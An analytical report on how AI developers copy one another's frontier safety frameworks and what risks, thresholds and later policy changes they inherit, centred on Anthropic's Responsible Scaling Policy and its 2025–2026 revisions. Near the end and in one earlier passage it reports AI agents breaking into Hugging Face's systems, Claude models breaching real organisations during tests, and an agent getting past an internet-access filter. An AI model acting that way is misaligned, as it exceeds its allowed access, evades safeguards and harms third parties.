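# Whether AI developers that copy a frontier lab's safety practices inherit its risks and choices

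## What developers copy from one another, and what it means to inherit a risk

On 6 February 2025 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, published a policy for keeping its most capable AI models from causing severe harm. It was one of the first AI companies in the Middle East to have such a policy, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). On its website, G42 credits "industry best practices" and the help of two outside groups, SaferAI and METR. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It had already worked with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, on the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

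G42's and Anthropic's policies are similar in places. Both set a threshold for how much a model can help someone with little training who wants a biological weapon. G42 writes of "an individual with only introductory biology experience", and Anthropic, in its May 2025 version, of "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) puts similar passages from a dozen companies side by side. Similar wording doesn't prove who copied whom, and METR notes that each policy has its own approach, but G42 openly says that it built on others' work.

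Most of this borrowing is sensible. But the company being copied may have made a mistake or accepted a risk that the borrower would have refused, or it may rewrite its rules next year. Does the borrower inherit those mistakes, risks and changes too?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In this report, the leader is the developer whose safety practice others copy, and a follower is a developer that takes a safety practice from a leader instead of working out its own.

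### How a safety framework works

G42's document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, when it acts, and what it then does. The developer acts when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. That protection consists of safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as filtering dangerous requests and securing the model's weights against theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief could use them to run the model without any filter.

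OpenAI's framework shows how the three fit together. One of its thresholds is "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models for this capability and has committed not to release a model that reaches the threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

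In 2025 developers had to act on rules of this sort. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research for governments, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections for new models, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. None of the three had shown that its model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but they acted because their tests could not rule it out.

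### What followers take

Safety documents are the easiest thing for developers to copy, and this copying is the easiest to see. METR counted twelve companies with a safety framework by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, nine set capability thresholds, and only eight say when they would stop developing a model, so followers copy some elements and leave out others. Some also name their sources. Google, for example, lists policy pages from Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) among the material that informed it.

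Developers can copy from one another indirectly. METR has released an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) into the public domain, so any developer may reuse the text. METR drew it mainly from a European Union code of practice and partly from its own summary of what companies had already published. A passage can therefore move from a leading developer's policy into METR's summary, then into the example, and then into the policy of a company whose staff never opened the original. METR warns that the example is not necessarily its idea of a good framework.

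A company can copy another's public pledge without doing the work it promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one point listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A newer pledge concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic made this pledge in September 2026, and InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon announced a similar plan.

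Developers can also share suppliers, such as the testers who examine a model before release, the advisers who help draft a policy, and the contractors who write test questions or run the test environment. They can do so without reading each other's policies. Two developers that hire the same tester share that tester's blind spots, and may not know that they do.

Developers also copy training methods and data. A common way to make a model behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Bengio and colleagues call the technique well established, but add that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. A developer that adopts the method inherits this weakness. Companies that publish their models' weights and companies that keep them secret copy methods from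 each other. A follower can also train its model on text that a leader's model wrote.

### What a follower inherits

Errors are the clearest example of an inherited risk. Suppose a leading developer, Alder, tests its models with a biology quiz and sets a threshold of 60 percent for extra safeguards. A bug in the scoring program marks right answers as wrong whenever the model adds a warning. Alder's new model should score 70 percent but scores 45, so Alder sells it without the extra safeguards. Birch, a follower, runs the same quiz with the same program on a similar model and is falsely reassured in the same way. If Birch had written its own quiz, it would have made mistakes too, perhaps worse ones, but probably not this one. The two companies' results would then have differed, and somebody might have looked into why.

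Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a part, a supplier or a method. A developer that copies a frontier lab's safety practices gets the benefit of the lab's better work, but the field loses an independent second opinion. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit depends on the size of each effect.

A follower can even inherit an error from a test it never ran. METR's template for less advanced developers, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, sometimes lets a company argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability because the model is generally no more capable than one that has already been tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a similar shortcut among the common types of assessment: a developer checks whether its new model scores lower in biology than a model already considered safe enough to release. These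 comparisons save a lot of work, but if the verdict on the older model was wrong, the mistake carries over to every model compared with it.

Leading labs do discover such errors in their own practices. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means sealing a model off from the systems around it. A developer that had copied OpenAI's arrangements in June would have copied the weakness too, and would then have had to learn about the repair.

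A developer that copies another's choice of how much risk to accept can end up with much more risk, even if its safeguards work as intended. Suppose Alder accepts a filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred. It sells only to companies whose identity it has checked and expects about a hundred dangerous requests a year, so about one gets through. Birch copies the figure and builds an equally good filter, but it opens its model to the general public and receives a hundred thousand dangerous requests a year, so about a thousand get through.

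Birch might have accepted that if it had thought about it, but it may not have noticed that there was anything to decide. Bengio and colleagues find that the field has no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk or for tying capabilities to it. Companies often make the decision implicitly, through what they do after a test result, such as whether they delay a release, and they may never write down a figure. Somebody at the leading company still made that judgement with its own customers and finances in mind, and a follower that copies the resulting rule adopts the judgement too.

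A follower can also inherit the leader's later decisions. Suppose Alder promises to give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release, and Birch writes in its policy that it will give testers as long as Alder does. A year later, when a rival is about to overtake it, Alder cuts the period to ten days. Birch's testers now get ten days as well, though nobody at Birch decided to shorten the period.

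### Fixed and moving copies

Birch has a moving copy, because it defined its practice as whatever the leader does at the time. A developer can also tie its practice to the industry as a whole. Suppose that a third company, Cedar, read Alder's policy in the same week as Birch and wrote "thirty days" into its own. Cedar has a fixed copy, a practice copied as it stood on one date, so it stays at thirty days when Alder goes down to ten.

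Cedar is the prudent one here as long as the leader loosens its rules for bad reasons. If Alder had instead lengthened the period to sixty days after an accident, Birch would have done the same, and Cedar's testers would still have had thirty. If Alder shortened the period because its testers always finished in eight days, three weeks of Cedar's testing period are idle.

Real documents use both fixed and moving reference points. METR's template for less advanced developers uses a fixed one. It has a company compare its models with the frontier of early 2024, a date METR gives only as an example. Once a model is no longer clearly behind that frontier, the company must start much more thorough tests. Because the reference point is fixed, even a company well behind its rivals will eventually reach it as its models improve. If the template had used the best current models instead, a company that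 always stayed a year behind would never have to start those tests, however dangerous its models became.

Under its framework, Google can judge its protection of a model's weights to be adequate on the basis, among other possible grounds, that it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If the others weaken their security, the level that counts as adequate on this ground falls too.

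The date of a fixed copy matters because the original policy can change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and four of them appeared between February and May 2026. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's claim to have adopted Anthropic's approach unless it includes the date of the version it copied.

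### Why followers copy

Copying takes little effort. METR's template has blanks for the test scores and the names of the responsible committee and the auditor, and a small team could fill it in within days. Doing the work from scratch is harder. One test that the template suggests for chemical and biological weapons compares how well people without expert training carry out harmless tasks that call for similar skills, with and without the model's help. The developer needs participants, laboratory time and specialists who can design safe stand-ins for dangerous work.

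Specialists are scarce, and even they can't answer some questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores companies' policies, suggests that setting risk tolerances and measuring the risk of frontier AI may require methods that don't exist yet. Organisations tend to imitate one another when they are uncertain. *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025), which comes from accounting research, describes how they adopt what they perceive as best practice, and lists this alongside pressure from law and professional norms.

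AI developers also face outside pressure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and a company writing one will naturally look at what others have published. Customers have begun to ask questions too. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts advises companies that buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and security with their suppliers, since these will probably shape future contracts. A supplier can answer more easily if it has a document that resembles a well-known one.

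Staff also put pressure on developers, though the evidence for this is indirect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* mentions a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways to pace frontier AI. They addressed the US government, not their employers. Still, a company that wants to hire and keep such people has a reason to adopt the safety practices they respect.

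*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the possibility that companies with less capable models face less pressure, and so have less reason to explain in detail how they manage risk. If so, their versions of the safety practices they copy would probably be less detailed.

Leading AI developers often want others to adopt their safety practices. Google argues in its framework that some protections do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned their own standards body, without government oversight. Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival AI company Cohere, sees a commercial motive in the top laboratories' calls for stricter safety. InfoCom reports his argument that these calls could preserve the laboratories' lead by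 letting them set the rules for everyone else. Gomez has his own interest in making this argument, but a rule can be good for safety and still suit the company that wrote it better than the company that copies it.

The company that leads in safety practice may not be the one that leads in capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave some of its best marks on single criteria to companies outside the five it treats as the frontier. A company can also lead the others and still score poorly. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 percent and OpenAI 35, compared with 25 for Microsoft and 21 for Amazon, so a perfect copy of Anthropic's governance rules would score below 50 percent.

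The gap between the two kinds of leadership can hurt a follower whose models are stronger than those of the company it copies, because the follower will meet new dangers first, with rules the leader has never had to use. A follower can also become a leader. The National wrote that G42's framework might serve as a model for others, and any company that adopts it will get G42's own choices along with everything G42 took from others.

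## How Anthropic's safety policy became the model for others

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and wrote it largely for models that nobody had built yet. The policy focuses on catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events that an AI model directly causes, that wouldn't have happened without it, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

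### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which it based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 is for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but most of the information it could provide was available through a search engine, and the rest was too unreliable to be of much use.

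A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure its systems so well that criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try hard to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and it could release the model only if they failed. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could protect them. Without this promise, a company could cross a threshold and continue after only reporting it.

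The policy did not define level 4. Anthropic promised to do so before training its first level 3 model and described the whole approach as "building the airplane while flying it".

By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out four capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for AI that automates AI research. If testers couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as though it were above. The commitment to pause had become weaker in one respect. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Almost twenty months after the first version, Anthropic still hadn't described the level 4 safeguards.

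### From one company to twelve

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy its safety policy. The company wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. The October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists "exportable" among three qualities that Anthropic wanted its approach to have. Anthropic also hoped that the policy would serve as a "prototype for other companies", a phrase that remained in the May 2025 version.

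Some parts of the policy don't transfer well to other companies. For example, a model crosses the lower of the two AI research thresholds when it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Another company would have to define the threshold by its own junior staff, whose work may be easier or harder.

After Anthropic, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, both by May 2024, when governments and companies met in Seoul. Companies without a framework promised there to write one, with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduced them, according to the text quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026). In August, METR set out the elements that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's documents had in common.

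Bengio and colleagues found that companies announced over half of the twelve known safety frameworks in 2025. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again in December, so nearly all of that year's growth came in the first three months.

None of the twelve companies is Chinese. 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI were among the Seoul signatories that METR listed without a framework. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework at the time.

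### What followers took and what they left out

The table compares four frameworks with Anthropic's May 2025 policy, using quotations and scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. "Shared" means only that both companies have the feature, regardless of who thought of it first.

| Company | Shared with Anthropic | Missing or vaguer | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Graded thresholds; a promise to halt development at the highest one | An executive in charge of risk; the level of security that counts as enough | A standing safety advisory group; thresholds for cyberattacks |
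| Meta | Graded thresholds; a promise to stop development if safeguards fail | Details of its security; what it means by reducing risk to "moderate" levels | Written scenarios for each catastrophe, including fraud on a large scale |
| Amazon | Critical thresholds; reports to senior leadership when a model crosses one | Which safeguards against misuse apply at which level of ability | Almost three pages on security, with named encryption standards |
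| G42 | Levels with matching safeguards; anonymous reporting of breaches; yearly outside reviews | Safeguards against misuse at level 4 | A management committee for AI risk |

G42 and Anthropic both have a gap at level 4. G42 may have copied a structure whose top level was unfinished, or it may have studied the problem itself and found, as Anthropic had, that nobody yet knows how to protect a model at that level.

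Naver, the South Korean internet company, has a testing rule that resembles Anthropic's but uses different numbers. Anthropic thoroughly tests a model again when its effective compute, a measure of how much training went into it, has grown fourfold, or when six months of smaller improvements have accumulated. Naver does so every three months or when performance has grown sixfold. Training effort and performance are different quantities, so we can't tell from these numbers which company tests more often as its models improve.

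### Whether the thresholds spread too

Other companies certainly adopted the structure of Anthropic's policy, though the common impression is that they did not adopt its thresholds and security levels. Anterola and colleagues report that, by METR's count, nine of the twelve companies say when they would halt the release of a model, nine say how often they test, and all twelve have some way of holding themselves to account. But METR counts only whether an element is present. When SaferAI's researchers rated how firmly each company had committed to a testing schedule, seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less.

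Some companies' thresholds resemble Anthropic's more closely than others. G42's wording on biological weapons is close to Anthropic's. On automated AI research, all three leading companies watch for a large acceleration of progress but describe it differently. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as its example and now refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. Anthropic's higher threshold is a "dramatic acceleration". Anterola and colleagues still drafted a common minimum that covers all three.

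Other developers had no cyberattack threshold to copy from Anthropic, which listed cyberattacks as a danger to investigate. OpenAI set two thresholds, and a model reaches the lower one if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind set one, based on how much additional harm the model's help is expected to cause. Anterola and colleagues think the two companies have roughly the same harm in mind. Even so, a model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's if its help wasn't expected to cause enough additional harm.

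Security levels hardly spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives security measures scores ranging from 74 percent for Amazon to zero for Naver and xAI, with Anthropic and OpenAI both at 40. xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Google DeepMind took its levels from RAND, an American research organisation, and G42 wrote a goal that explicitly covers state-backed thieves, whereas Anthropic's level 3 focuses on thieves without state backing.

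The impression is right on security but only about a third right on thresholds. One likely reason is that a company can adopt a set of safety levels quickly, while guarding model weights against a foreign intelligence service takes money and slows its own researchers.

### How much the followers committed themselves to

SaferAI's researchers scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments ("we will") earned higher scores than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

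Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 came third with 24, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18, about half of Anthropic's score, so the typical follower had adopted the outline of a safety framework without much of the detail.

The researchers then imagined a company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion. It would score 54 percent. Copying this widely could triple the typical score, but a company that only copies can't earn the remaining 46 points. For example, no company has written down how likely a severe harm must be before it becomes unacceptable.

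The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best available was 75 percent. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could borrow these practices from each other or from banks. In risk analysis, the median was 17 percent and the best available was only 39 percent.

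On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers suggest that the frontier companies may have something to learn from the others, or that the others may make bolder promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Which of the two explanations is more plausible depends on the promise. The first seems better for Amazon's high security score, since much of that score comes from describing encryption services that Amazon already runs. The second fits a promise about a kind of model that the company is years away from building. A follower that picks the most impressive passage from each framework should find out whether anyone has ever had to act on that passage.

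The scores can't settle this, since they measure what companies wrote. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report such results. A company could also get a good score for a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

### Where the thresholds came from

A follower that copies a threshold will probably assume that somebody worked it out. Anterola and colleagues conclude that companies set them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". They then tried to do better by estimating how much harm a model adds. For each kind of attack they use

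expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs a million dollars. The expected harm is 20 million dollars. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, the figure becomes 60 million, so the model adds 40 million.

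This line of work led to a proposal that developers add safeguards against cyberattacks once their model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate clearly above zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The proposal is based on that change from never to sometimes, so it would still hold if the estimates of harm turned out to be wrong. Many of the numbers behind those estimates are the researchers' own assumptions.

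For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number, yet this is where G42's threshold most resembles Anthropic's. Both companies may have set the threshold at a sensible level, but their agreement is not evidence of that if one copied the other or both got it from the same adviser.

In their model, the added harm also depends heavily on who can use a system. Under the central assumptions, the developer of an AI system that can carry out such attacks would have to cut dangerous exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level for an openly available service to keep the added harm under a billion dollars a year. The percentage is illustrative, but it suggests how far the risk from a follower with looser access could exceed the leader's.

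### Copying a draft

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) defends companies that publish commitments before they can justify them. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a short list of accidents that could damage a reactor core. Medicines regulators ask for trials that measure effects chosen in advance. AI could go wrong in many more ways, and the models that worry people most don't exist yet, so nobody can study them. Making AI risk management as rigorous as it is in these older industries could take decades.

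Until then, some people would stop AI development and others would hold off on regulation. Karnofsky finds neither attractive. He proposes that companies treat safety commitments like products, releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He calls such commitments "a sort of minimum viable product", and he would like critics to complain less about missing rigour and more about companies that rarely revise their commitments or never resolve the open questions in them.

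This is a good defence of Anthropic in 2023, because a policy with a blank level 4 was more useful than none and Anthropic said openly that the policy would change. But the defence depends on Anthropic making those changes. A company that copies the draft without a process for revising it is left with an unjustified first attempt. It may also lack the means to improve the policy, since Anthropic learns from testing its own models, and a company with weaker models or fewer testers will learn less.

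Revising a framework isn't enough either. xAI put specific capability thresholds into the draft of its framework in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version of the framework, in August, dropped the capability thresholds and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records a similar loss of precision between two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. Companies sometimes change a threshold because they have learned it was wrong, and sometimes because it has become inconvenient. Outsiders, including developers deciding whether to adopt the change, can't tell which reason applies unless the company explains it.

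Karnofsky also wanted more companies to take part, which would speed up learning if they tried different things. Twelve companies using the same draft would learn only about that draft. Bengio and colleagues point out that the variety among frameworks makes coordination harder but may show over time which approaches work best.

### Copying, common sources and independent invention

Some frameworks may resemble Anthropic's because they also drew on METR's work, rather than because they copied Anthropic. Anthropic wrote its first policy "in the spirit of" a framework that METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. METR claims to have introduced the concept in 2023, and it offers to help any frontier lab that is considering such a policy.

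Companies that based their policies on METR's original idea could all have inherited any mistake in it, but the others may have avoided mistakes that Anthropic introduced in 2023. A company that signed the Seoul commitments had to write down thresholds whether or not its staff had read Anthropic's, so the presence of thresholds in a 2025 framework is weak evidence of where they came from.

Acknowledgements, such as G42's thanks to METR and SaferAI, are better evidence, and so are arbitrary details that two companies share. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used the same two magnitudes in 2023. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars. Any careful company might define severe harm, but two working separately would be unlikely to choose the same pair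 of magnitudes. OpenAI and Anthropic could still have both taken them from a third party.

Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of copying. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, advises companies on where to put their "ASL-4 threshold (or equivalent)". Anthropic's levels had become a convenient way to discuss any company's policy, including those of companies that had worked out their own.

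A change in Anthropic's own policy could provide stronger evidence of copying. If Anthropic dropped a commitment and other companies soon dropped theirs, without new test results or a new law to explain it, it would be hard to believe they had decided independently. Anthropic dropped such a commitment in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its policy.

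## What followers did when Anthropic changed course in 2026

Anthropic changed its safety practice twice in 2026, in opposite directions. In February it withdrew its promise to pause when its safeguards weren't ready. In November it delayed its next model and held back other models, although it said no accident had forced it to. If other developers follow Anthropic, we would expect some to have loosened their rules after February and slowed down after November.

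### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The table compares the earlier rules with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release (2023); quickly bring the interim risk down to acceptable levels (2025) | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; Anthropic publishes its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk |
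| Which risk counts | The risk from Anthropic's own models | The risk from all developers together |
| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Levels 4 and above, which Anthropic would define later | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic can't promise to follow alone |

In a post the same day, Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with the old rules. It had hoped that its thresholds would help the industry and governments agree on when a model had become dangerous, but the thresholds turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

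Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth instead. Anthropic had put its level 3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, but it doubted it could do the same at higher levels. RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

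Anthropic has kept its level 3 protections but no longer plans to list the safeguards of the next level. For more dangerous models, it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. This is awkward for a follower such as G42, which also has a gap at level 4. A company that was waiting for Anthropic to finish the system of levels will have to finish it alone or replace it.

### Why Anthropic wouldn't promise to pause alone

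Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted together but nobody gains much by acting alone. It argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation hadn't arisen yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

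The effect of one company's pause on total risk depends partly on where its customers go. Suppose that Alder and Birch each have a million customers. Alder is more careful, so its models carry one unit of risk per million customers, while Birch's carry three, for a total of four. If Alder pauses and all its customers move to Birch, the total rises to six. If only a quarter of them move and the rest wait, it falls to 3.75. With these numbers, Alder's pause raises the total risk only if more than a third of its customers switch.

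Now suppose that Birch pauses. Even if all its customers move to Alder, the total falls from four to two. Anthropic's argument therefore works only for a developer that is more careful than the rivals who would replace it, and a careless follower would be wrong to borrow it. The follower might not notice the mistake, since most companies probably consider themselves among the careful ones. The example leaves out the loss of safety research, which is hard to quantify, but a developer that does little of this research would lose little of it by pausing.

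### What Anthropic put in its place

Version 3.0 has two lists of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its rivals do and one that it recommends to the whole industry. The lists differ greatly for some dangers, such as a model that could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such a model so well that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal it, which would probably require RAND's second-highest security level. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing level 3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to governments on detecting such threats early.

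The lists also differ on AI that can automate research. The industry recommendation includes controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and closer study of how its models behave. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

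A follower that now wants to copy Anthropic's practices has to choose between the lists. Anthropic has committed to following only the shorter one, which is also cheaper to implement.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards and other work, and Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress. It calls the goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals", though it will try not to lower one simply because it can't reach it. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, the protections in place and the overall risk that remains. They cover every publicly available model and any internal model that adds significant risk. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, but none of these applied yet in February.

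Other leading developers already publish risk reports similar to Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, has found those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google useful because they often reveal things that embarrass the company. But he can't see how to write a rule for such reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. A company can publish a report that looks much like Anthropic's without being as candid.

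Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from 2 April, kept the collective-action argument but changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the February version, a model would have crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. From April, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was progressing twice as fast as it would have without AI's help, plausibly because of that help.

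Anthropic defined "twice as fast" as two years' progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years' progress would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this in one year.

The February threshold used past progress as its baseline. The April threshold instead uses an estimate of how fast AI would progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe, so two honest companies could use Anthropic's wording and disagree about whether they had crossed the threshold. Even a careful copy of version 3.0 was out of date within six weeks.

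### Whether the promise was unconditional

The person who led the February rewrite defended it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Critics replied in the comments that Anthropic had presented its promise to pause as unconditional.

Anthropic's own description supports the critics here. In version 3.0, it writes that its previous policy had committed it to keeping risk at acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

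The rewrite also had some justification. Anthropic had always intended to revise the policy, as Karnofsky thought companies should. If Anthropic had come to believe it couldn't keep the promise at higher levels, it was better to admit this before a dangerous model arrived than afterwards. But people who expected the details to change could still reasonably have thought the promise to pause would stay.

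Anyone who relied on Anthropic's promise to stop at its thresholds took a risk that was easy to miss, because Anthropic could withdraw the promise by publishing a new version of its policy. A company that adopted its own thresholds in 2024 partly because of that promise took this risk.

### What followers did after February

Other companies' rules didn't automatically change when Anthropic's did. A follower with its own framework had usually copied the idea into it, so it would have had to decide for itself to drop its promise. At most seven other companies could have done so, since METR had found eight with such a promise and Anthropic was presumably one of them.

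The clearest examples of loosening, at xAI and Google DeepMind, date from 2025, so Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite can't have caused them. They may even have influenced the rewrite, since Anthropic said it was worried about developers with weaker protections.

It is still unclear whether any of the seven dropped its promise later in 2026 because Anthropic had. The best evidence would be two versions of a company's framework, one from before February with the promise and one from after without it, with no new law or accident in between that could explain the change. The case would be stronger if the company began using Anthropic's collective-action argument at the same time.

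OpenAI's conduct suggests that Anthropic's change of course did not spread to it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and says this came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic had stopped promising to pause alone seven months earlier. However, a company can keep pausing while it quietly weakens its written promises, or leave them in place without ever pausing.

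### The pauses of August and September

Developers can also slow down at about the same time because they have had similar accidents, which is probably what happened in August. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

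OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and was pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Each company had its own accident to deal with, and it's easy to imagine both doing the same if the other hadn't existed, so the dates alone aren't enough to conclude that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

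The September pause is harder to interpret. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. OpenAI announced its pause less than two weeks later. Its leaders may have found it easier to stop after a rival had called for slower progress. However, Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an accident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. Unlike Amodei's essay, the accident explains why OpenAI stopped that week and why it stopped using its strongest models with tools.

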